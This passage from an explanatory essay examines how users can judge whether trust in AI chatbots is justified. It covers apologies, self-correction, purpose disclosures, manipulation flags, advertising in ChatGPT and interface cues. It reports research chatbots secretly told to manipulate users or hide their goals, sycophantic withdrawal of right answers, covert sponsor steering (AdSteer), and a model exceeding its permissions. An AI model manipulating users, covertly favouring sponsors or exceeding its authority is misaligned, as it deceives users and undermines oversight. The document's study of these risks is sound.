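Kim and colleagues' explanation fits chatbots poorly. It depends on people giving successes more weight than failures when they judge competence, but in the survey by Vafa and colleagues, a model's errors changed respondents' expectations more often than its successes did.

An apology's promise to do better also means less from a chatbot. An accountant who apologises can study the tax rules, but a chatbot's apology normally doesn't change the underlying model, so the same question in a new conversation may get the same wrong answer. A chatbot's denial is even less informative. The accountant knows whether she acted on purpose, but a chatbot can deny favouring a lender whether or not its training produced that bias, and its developer may have trained it to make that denial.

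Experiments with robots have given mixed results, according to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Some resemble the findings on trust between people. In a study by Sebo and colleagues, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), an apology helped when people put the robot's error down to a lack of competence. In an experiment on explanations, described in the same paper, blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. But in experiments summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies that accepted blame did better than denials, and denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing.

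*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises became less effective at restoring trust as a robot's failures accumulated, and that a broken promise reduced trust more than simpler attempts at repair did. People were right to become less forgiving, since by then they had evidence that the robot's apologies did not prevent further failures.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested which apologies people prefer from a chatbot. It showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of a gender stereotype, invented a citation or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. Each apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an expression of regret for the harm or an explanation of the cause. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured the expression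 of regret for the stereotype and had no clear preference for the invented citation.

These choices do not show whether any apology restored trust, or whether it should have. For each error, every apology came with the same successful fix, so the preferred apologies were no better evidence that the chatbot would do well next time. An explanation could help if it were true and showed users where to expect further errors. For example, if a chatbot blames an error in its career advice on stereotypes in its training data, the user has a reason to check its other career advice. But like displayed reasoning, such an explanation may not reflect the real cause.

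### Chatbots that correct themselves

A correction is more useful to users than an apology because it replaces the wrong answer. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared three ways of delivering a correction. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page, or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. The figures below use seven-point scales and, judging from the published statistics, appear to cover about 102 participants.

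| Source of the correction | Drop in belief in the myth | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the myth by similar amounts, but people rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise when it corrected itself. Their comments suggest they interpreted the same scripted error differently. Several people in the self-correction group took the correction as a sign of honesty and the error as a mistake made in good faith. One person in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly to hide that it wanted to lie.

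Sen and Lee say that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment cannot show this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and every group saw an error and a correction. Self-correction may have raised trust, outside correction may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Sen and Lee also report that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew delivered the correction, but each group had only about 34 people.

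The evidence participants had did not justify their extra trust in Drew. The researchers had decided in advance who would deliver the correction, so participants could not infer from it how accurate Drew would be on another question. Sen and Lee also cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more capable than agents that made none. If the agents were otherwise alike, people gave more credit for correcting an error than for answering correctly the first time.

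Outside such experiments, self-correction can justify more trust, but usually only a little. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and later corrects five of them. Of the 95 answers it leaves alone, 80 (84%) are right, compared with 80% of all answers before the corrections. A user who concludes from the five corrections that the assistant catches its mistakes will over-rely on the 15 wrong answers that remain.

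It also matters whether the assistant withdraws only wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer and in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. A concession was strong evidence that the original answer was wrong. But those models had instructions to hold their position. A sycophantic assistant may also withdraw right answers when a user objects, which would make its corrections weaker evidence of error.

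Neither chatbot experiment on repair involved an assistant that could benefit from its errors. A loan assistant that favours a sponsor could apologise for every error the borrower catches and leave the others in place. The borrower would learn more about its motives from which errors it corrects without prompting than from its apologies. Those apologies are no reason to trust the assistant if it volunteers corrections when a mistake makes the sponsor's loan look too expensive, but waits for the borrower to notice when a mistake makes the loan look too cheap.

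## Telling users whose interests an assistant serves

An assistant that favours a sponsor can still be accurate about nearly everything. Suppose it recommends the sponsor's loan whenever that loan costs only slightly more than the cheapest one, which happens in 15 of every 100 comparisons. In the other 85 it recommends the cheapest loan, and it adds up the fees correctly in all 100.

Suppose a borrower thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has this bias, checks the sums in ten comparisons and finds no mistakes. The borrower's estimate should stay at 10%, because the biased assistant gets the sums right too. If the borrower instead works out which loan was cheapest in each comparison and finds that the assistant chose it every time, the estimate should fall to about 2%, because the biased assistant has only about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of choosing the cheapest loan all ten times.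 However, a borrower who can do this second check without help hardly needs the assistant.

Good output is evidence of good motives only when bad motives would have led to different output, and users can seldom check those cases. They need other evidence, such as the instructions the assistant has received or the payments its developer accepts.

### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a simpler disclosure. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive, and whether a notice about the chatbot's purpose has a larger effect.

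In the last week of July, 1,500 adults in the UK rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The study used 60 policies on which an earlier experiment had found chatbots fairly persuasive.

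Support rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. It rose by only 6.3 points among the remaining participants, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

The label on its own probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. The analysis ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is evidence against relying on Article 50's chatbot disclosure duty to protect people from persuasion. Labels may still be useful where people might not realise that a machine made the content, such as on images in a social media feed.

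All participants also knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no instructions could have guessed that it had an agenda. The fuller notice added the chatbot's method and its instructions to hide its goal, and these details may have caused much of the notice's effect. The experiment cannot separate their effects because participants who saw the notice saw all of it at once.

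The result contrasts with the labels tested by Ibrahim and colleagues, which warned of flattery and lowered trust without reliably weakening the chatbot's influence. A notice of purpose lets people work out which way to adjust their judgment. If they know that a chatbot will argue for a new tax whatever the facts, they can ignore its conclusion and discount its choice of evidence. People who are sure they are right can't work out which way to adjust from a warning about flattery. People may also be readier to resist a campaign that tries to change their mind than a chatbot that supports what they already believe.

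The two results are also closer than they seem. Halving the shift in attitudes was an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and the warnings about flattery could have reduced people's feeling of being in the right by as much as 0.20.

Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions shifted their views less, but that does not necessarily mean they were better calibrated. The policy questions had no correct answer and the chatbot may have made some good arguments, so these participants could have discounted sound evidence along with weak evidence. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot they knew was manipulative had changed their minds.

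Campaigns have little reason to publish such a notice voluntarily. Participants who saw the instructions rated the chatbot as more manipulative, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign could also describe its purpose misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest building on the EU's rules for political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots.

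### Flagging manipulation during a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points to the sentence in which a chatbot applies pressure, which a notice shown at the start cannot do. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring high-risk financial decisions.

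About half of the participants used the DISARM interface. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative. After that, each reply that used a manipulative tactic had a tag identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and read how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used across the whole conversation.

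Participants with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, and those with DISARM moved 3.3 points. Confidence in their final opinions rose by about 11 points in both groups. DISARM also changed how participants rated the chatbot. The table gives the differences from the ordinary chat window in standard deviations.

| Rating | Effect of DISARM |
|---|---|
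| The chatbot is ethical | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | −0.78 |
| It is capable | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on its advice | −0.52 |

Information about motives affected both kinds of trust. Perceived capability fell by half a standard deviation, which is considerable, and reliability, which is also part of performance-based trust, fell almost as far as the ratings of ethics and intentions. Smith and colleagues interpret the drop in perceived capability differently, suggesting that participants did not necessarily think the chatbot less competent, only less trustworthy in how it used its competence. It is partly reasonable for motives to affect both kinds of trust, since advice shaped by a hidden aim is likely to be worse, however skilful the chatbot is.

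After the researchers told everyone at the end of the study what the chatbot had been trying to do, both groups also thought less of AI assistants in general than they had before the study. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell 0.32 standard deviations further among people who had used DISARM. The other three attitudes, including the belief that assistants give competent advice, showed no such difference. These participants had learned a great deal about one chatbot that researchers had built to manipulate them, which is weak evidence about the assistants they use at home.

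People rarely challenged the chatbot's intentions, even when they could see the tags. Under 5% of their 1,927 messages did so, while 28% disputed what the chatbot had said and 40% contained no resistance. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but the researchers did not assign people to resist, so this may reflect how persuasive each person already found the chatbot.

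The experiment makes DISARM look more useful than it would be in practice, because the tags were based on the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. Nobody outside the company would have access to such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels barely matched either person's (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A detector that had only the text would therefore miss some manipulation and flag some honest advice.

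The experiment also had no honest chatbot. Every tagged reply served a harmful aim, so participants who rejected them all did well. It is not known whether they would have kept listening to an honest assistant after a few false alarms. The results therefore show that DISARM reduces a chatbot's influence, but not that it helps users tell honest assistants from harmful ones.

### Advertising in chatbots

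Both experiments used a chatbot with an unusual secret goal. Advertising could give the makers of popular assistants a more common reason to steer their users.

OpenAI's position on advertising has changed quickly. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By November 2025 he was no longer "totally against" ads, but said it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a higher ranking in ChatGPT's recommendations. In January 2026 OpenAI published principles for an advertising test. One of them, "answer independence", is a promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

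The test began in the United States in February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Ads appear below the answer with a "sponsored" label. Before the launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI planned to keep ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The system chooses ads partly from the current conversation and what the user seems to want. If personalisation is on, it may also use the user's wider activity in ChatGPT, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers.

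OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads had reached 89 countries and drawn more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses.

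Other companies have tried putting ads inside answers. *GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft's Bing Chat and the search assistant Perplexity as examples. In January, Google was testing a feature that gives its AI access to a user's Google data. The Decoder expected Google to use this for targeted advertising eventually, but Google had not announced such a plan.

Users can see whether an ad is separate from the answer and has a label. They cannot see whether the answer above it would have been the same without the advertiser. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, describe a way of working sponsored names into an answer with no separate ad. A language model writes by choosing each next piece of text according to its probability, and AdSteer increases the probability of text that continues a sponsor's name:

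new probability ∝ old probability × e^b

Here *b* is the strength of the push. If the model has a 10% chance of continuing with the sponsor's name, a push of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and raises that chance to about 45%. AdSteer adds the push only when the model has already begun to write the name, and its training rewards wording that the model was already likely to produce. A reader would be unlikely to recognise the result as an ad. None of the companies above is known to use AdSteer, but it illustrates why the absence of a visible ad is not evidence that an answer is independent.

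In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Even if the company's own measurement is accurate, it doesn't show that users' trust is deserved, because trust would also stay the same if ads influenced the answers and nobody noticed.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

People often fail to notice when an assistant is promoting something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would yield a sponsored book about 20% of the time. In the table, each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants.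 Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
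| The same without labels, and with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A chatbot that listed sponsored books first without arguing for them had about as much influence as a search page. The effect was large only when the chatbot argued for the books. This suggests that the ads OpenAI places below ChatGPT's answers should have a modest influence, as long as the answers really are independent. Agents sponsored by businesses could be more like the chatbot that argued for the books.

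The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect between a reduction of about 12 points and an increase of one. The labels may therefore have helped somewhat, but most participants still chose a sponsored book. Paid promotion may not be much of a reason to reject a novel, because the novel could still be good. The stakes were also small, and unlike people with an opinion about a policy, participants had no existing choice to defend.

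There was no correct book, so choosing a sponsored one is not the same as over-reliance. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen the labels. Some people evidently valued a recommendation less once they knew it was sponsored.

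When told to hide its intent, the chatbot promoted books less successfully, but people were also less likely to notice the promotion. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion could do this and still sell nearly twice as many sponsored books as with the search page.

Companies may also lose trust by being open about ads. In a user study reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people found a chatbot less trustworthy and more biased when its answers contained ads. Disclosing the ads lowered their trust further and made them less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. Only three participants clicked the link that explained the advertising. More asked the chatbot to stop showing ads, so an explanation within the conversation might reach more people than a link.

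Some research on sponsored answers reports "trust" scores that do not measure users' trust. In GEM-BENCH, a language model assigns this score by rating how credible an answer seems and how biased the ad makes it look. Hu and colleagues report that one of their methods for inserting ads improved the score by up to 63%, and that human participants' evaluations agreed with the models'. But a model's rating does not show whether users would trust an assistant or follow its advice. An ad could also raise the score by looking less biased than it is, which would make users' calibration worse.

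### What a user can check

Manzini and colleagues say that users need evidence at three levels to know whether their trust is justified: the design of the assistant, the practices of its developer, and governance by third parties. They call for evidence of both competence and alignment, but users can learn little about alignment from their own checks.

Developers are supposed to test assistants before release, monitor them afterwards and study how features such as a friendly manner might give users a false impression. Users see little of this work, but they can run simple tests themselves. A borrower could ask for the same loan comparison twice, with the lenders' names swapped the second time. If the assistant recommends the same lender both times, something other than cost is influencing the recommendation. One such test proves little, because an assistant's answers vary by chance. The test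 also would not reveal a cheaper loan that the assistant never mentions.

Evidence about a developer's practices, such as published principles, internal review bodies and documentation of tests, is most useful when its claims are precise enough to be proved false. "Answer independence", the promise that ads do not influence the assistant's answers, could be such a claim. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no ads, so an investigator could put the same thousand shopping questions to an ad-free plan and an ad-supported one and compare the recommendations. If both plans used the same model, a difference would be a reason to doubt the promise. Finding no difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a bias trained into the model would affect both plans.

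A user can confirm that a company has published a principle, but publication is weak evidence that the company will keep it. Manzini and colleagues note that companies can immediately improve their reputations by signing up to commitments and often face few consequences for breaking them. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of a company betraying its customers' trust. Principles can also change, as Altman's statements about advertising did within 16 months.

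Users can learn more about whose interests an assistant serves from what its developer gives up than from what the developer promises. Suppose a developer cancels the release of a capable new model because it sometimes exceeded its permissions in internal tests. A user who tried the model on loan calculations might be impressed by every answer without discovering this problem. Greater ability would not correct this behavior and could make it more dangerous.

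The decision to give up a product would also be some evidence about the developer, because a company indifferent to how its models behave would be less likely to make it. But fear of lawsuits or regulators could lead to the same decision, and outsiders could not repeat the internal tests. The decision also would not show whether advertisers influence the answers of the developer's other models. A model that exceeds its authority is misaligned with its developer as well as its users, but an assistant that favours a sponsor may be doing what its developer wants. A company could therefore be strict about models exceeding their authority and still profit from an assistant that favours sponsors.

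Third-party governance covers laws, outside audits and ways for users to complain or seek compensation. An auditor with access to an assistant's instructions and its developer's contracts could find a commission that no borrower would detect from the answers. Users can check whether an audit or a legal duty exists and what it covers. Article 50, for instance, entitles them to know that they are talking to an AI, but not who paid for its advice. Users still have to trust that an audit was done well.

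Even a good audit may cover only part of a product that several companies built. An audit of the model, for example, will not reveal a commission paid to the company that built the loan assistant. Sharing the work in this way can also leave nobody clearly accountable when something goes wrong, which Manzini and colleagues call the problem of "many hands". To tell whose interests the assistant serves, a borrower would need to know which company earns money from the recommendation and whether anyone independent has examined that company.

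## Interface features meant to prompt checking

A borrower can seldom find out who earns money from an assistant's loan recommendation, but can check the fees it quotes against the contract. Designers have tried to encourage such checks with hedged wording, links to sources, confidence labels, warnings and enforced pauses. These features can help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or can only make them rely on the assistant more or less overall.

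### What a check costs

Checking takes time, so it can be sensible to skip it. Suppose an assistant tells a borrower what a loan will cost in fees, and such answers are wrong 10% of the time. Comparing the answer with the contract takes ten minutes and catches nine errors in ten. Working out the fees without the assistant takes 15 minutes, and the borrower gets them wrong 5% of the time. If the borrower values an hour at €24, the three options have these expected costs:

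| Option | Cost of time | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost if a mistake costs €20 | Expected cost if a mistake costs €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer unchecked | €0 | 10% | €2.00 | €200 |
| Check the answer | €4 | 1% | €4.20 | €24 |
| Work it out alone | €6 | 5% | €7.00 | €106 |

Checking the answer costs €4 and lowers the chance of a mistake by nine percentage points, so it is cheaper on average than accepting the answer unchecked only if a mistake would cost more than about €44 (4 / 0.09).

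If the fees are scattered through a long contract, checking the answer might take 20 minutes, longer than working out the fees without the assistant. The break-even point then rises to €89. A borrower who accepts every answer when less than €89 is at stake will sometimes accept a wrong one. This would count as over-reliance in an experiment, but it is still the cheapest policy available to the borrower.

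The calculation requires the borrower to know how often the assistant is wrong. Someone who thinks its error rate is 2% would see no point in even the ten-minute check unless a mistake cost more than €222. An interface can therefore encourage checking by giving users a better idea of how likely an answer is to be wrong, or by making the check quicker. It can also force users to spend time on an answer whether or not they think it worthwhile.

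### Statements of uncertainty

An assistant can express doubt in the answer itself. The review by Blanchard and colleagues includes an early experiment on such hedges, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no assistant, and the others used an AI search assistant that was wrong on half of the questions. Two of the groups with the assistant saw hedges on some answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could also search the internet.

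| Group | Final answers matching the assistant's | Correct final answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |
| Assistant without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| Assistant with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| Assistant with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |

The first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Because the assistant was wrong half the time and each question had two possible answers, we can use the averages to roughly estimate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers seems to have fallen from about 67% to 52%, while acceptance of right answers stayed above 90%. This improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones probably came from checking, because people reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and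 23% of the same assistant's other answers.

Even when the assistant hedged its answers, people who had it were no more accurate than those without it, and they took longer. Of the people without the assistant, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. For these questions, the assistant replaced internet searches that were quicker and more reliable. A more accurate assistant would have compared better.

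People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to depend on the assistant than people who saw none (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), although both groups considered it about equally trustworthy. A company that adds such hedges may improve its users' calibration but lose some of their business.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's", though a designer might treat these two phrases as interchangeable.

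Another approach is to highlight the words or passages the model is least certain about, so that users know where to look. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Highlighting can therefore lower reliance overall without making users much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

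### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An assistant can provide sources, which make an answer quicker to check, or an explanation, which the user can examine without leaving the page. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a study of 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

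| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When Theta showed only its answer, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Some would have given the same wrong answer without Theta, so the figures in the table overstate how many mistakes it caused.

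Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as statistically significant, so the safest reading is that explanations mainly increased reliance. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). This was the experiment's clearest improvement in how well people told right answers from wrong ones, though people who saw sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

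Explanations also made people less inclined to ask for more information. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% said they would ask a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Each participant had sources for four questions, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When people clicked on a source, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they had sources but did not click, they accepted right and wrong answers at about the same rate (75% and 76%). The people who clicked may have been more careful in other ways, so the sources may not explain all of this difference.

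Checking also took a lot of time relative to the gain in accuracy. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.08 minutes when they did not, and they were 10.9 percentage points more accurate when they clicked. If the clicks caused the whole improvement, each additional right answer took more than nine minutes of extra work, worth about $2.30 at the experiment's average pay of $14.70 an hour. But Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75, so participants had no financial reason to click.

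People say they check much more often than this. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, and 39 people said they never did. Looking something up online was the most common method, followed by reviewing the assistant's sources. The survey covered everyday use, where more may be at stake than in an experiment, but people may also remember checks they made better than ones they skipped.

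The sources in the experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant, and that the pages tended to be accurate. They cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made claims that the sources did not support. A borrower asking about a fee could still be reassured by a link they never open, even if the page does not mention the fee.

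Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" to the two-thirds question, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the whole continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Differences between the questions could explain part of this gap, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment also cannot show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

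An acceptance rate of nearly 70% is high for an answer that the text below it refutes. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions so that users don't have to look for them.

### Confidence labels and other factuality indicators

Warren and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen, Meta and OpenAI, use the term *factuality indicator* for any feature that helps people judge whether an answer is true. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of an assistant answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave doses of up to 7,400 mg a day, about three times the maximum in the correct answer.

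The screenshot showed either no indicator, source icons, or a statement of high or low confidence. Depending on the group, this statement was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or confident or cautious wording beside source icons. The researchers varied the level of confidence separately from whether the answer was right, partly to see what happens when an indicator is misleading.

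On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers with high-confidence indicators 3.77 and those with low-confidence indicators 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the indicators affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though they carried no information. The indicators had about the same effect on right and wrong answers.

These results suggest that if indicators always showed high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones, the two effects would add up and roughly double the gap between the ratings, to 0.3 points. If an assistant always displayed high confidence, ratings of right and wrong answers would rise together and the gap would stay the same. An indicator therefore has to be accurate to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and by this estimate even a perfect one would help only a little.

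Participants rated a picture and made no decision, so the experiment measured perceptions, not reliance. Although they could not open the sources, they gave higher trust ratings with source icons than with percentages. However, Warren and colleagues found that ratings with an indicator were often no different from ratings without one.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell by 1.4 points among people who learned the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 among those who learned it was right. Trust also fell further, on average, if the indicator had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and that indicators should therefore err on the side of caution. But people who saw high confidence also started with slightly more trust, so their trust had more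 room to fall.

In interviews, eight chatbot users disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". An indicator meant to show when checking is necessary would therefore discourage this user from checking.

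The interviewees wanted sources too, but some said they might not open them if they were in a hurry, and others had followed links to pages that did not exist. They preferred to see an excerpt from the source beside the claim it supported. If an assistant quoted the relevant clause of the contract under its figure, a borrower could check the figure in a few seconds instead of ten minutes, as long as the quotation was genuine.

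### General warnings and specific ones

Many chat windows carry a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Adding one costs companies almost nothing. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the features they reviewed. In one study, medical students who saw this warning took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not see it. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The labels about flattery tested by Ibrahim and colleagues likewise lowered people's trust in the AI more clearly than they reduced its influence.

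A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If a warning lowers that rate to 70%, the user rejects two more wrong answers but also eight more right ones. The warning could still help if it led the user to check those ten answers instead of rejecting them unchecked.

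More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. The same could apply to lessons about AI. A borrower who learns that a certain assistant often confuses the penalty for early repayment with the fee for late payment knows which line to check. Learning only that language models sometimes invent facts gives the borrower no reason to doubt one figure more than another.

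Such descriptions are harder to produce than a general warning because someone must test the system and find a pattern in its errors. That pattern may also change with the next update. Blanchard and colleagues note that no single experiment has yet compared how closely people check answers in different subject areas. Most studies cover one subject, such as medicine, so it is unclear to what extent people are more careful with high-stakes subjects without prompting.

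Companies may hope that warnings will protect them from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

### Pauses and other friction

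Some designers deliberately make it harder to accept an answer quickly. Psychologists call such features *cognitive forcing functions* because they are meant to make people think before following their first impulse. In the best-known study of them in AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people make nutrition decisions with suggestions from an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason cite this study as evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

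Friction can take forms other than waiting. Blanchard and colleagues describe one format in which the assistant's advice leads up to an answer without stating it, so users have to draw the conclusion themselves.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested two ten-second delays in their science quiz. When a participant's trust in the assistant was above 8 out of 10, the assistant's answer appeared and the participant had to wait before making a final choice. This pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the participant saw the message "The AI is thinking..." before the answer appeared, although the program was not doing any extra work. The researchers hoped this false message would make participants think better of the advice, but it made little difference.

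A pause gives people time but no new information, so it probably helps most when they already know something about the subject. Participants in the science quiz were right 67% of the time without help. A borrower who does not know how compound interest works could look at the assistant's calculation for ten minutes and be no better able to judge it.

### Interfaces that respond to the user's trust

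A feature that people see with every answer can lose its effect or become a nuisance. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore propose showing it only when a person's trust is unusually high or low. They used the trust rating that participants gave after each question to decide what would accompany the next answer:

- **Trust below 5:** The assistant gave three or four sentences in support of its answer. Participants could not make their final choice for 15 seconds, to encourage them to read the explanation.
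- **Trust above 8:** The assistant gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a *counter-explanation*.

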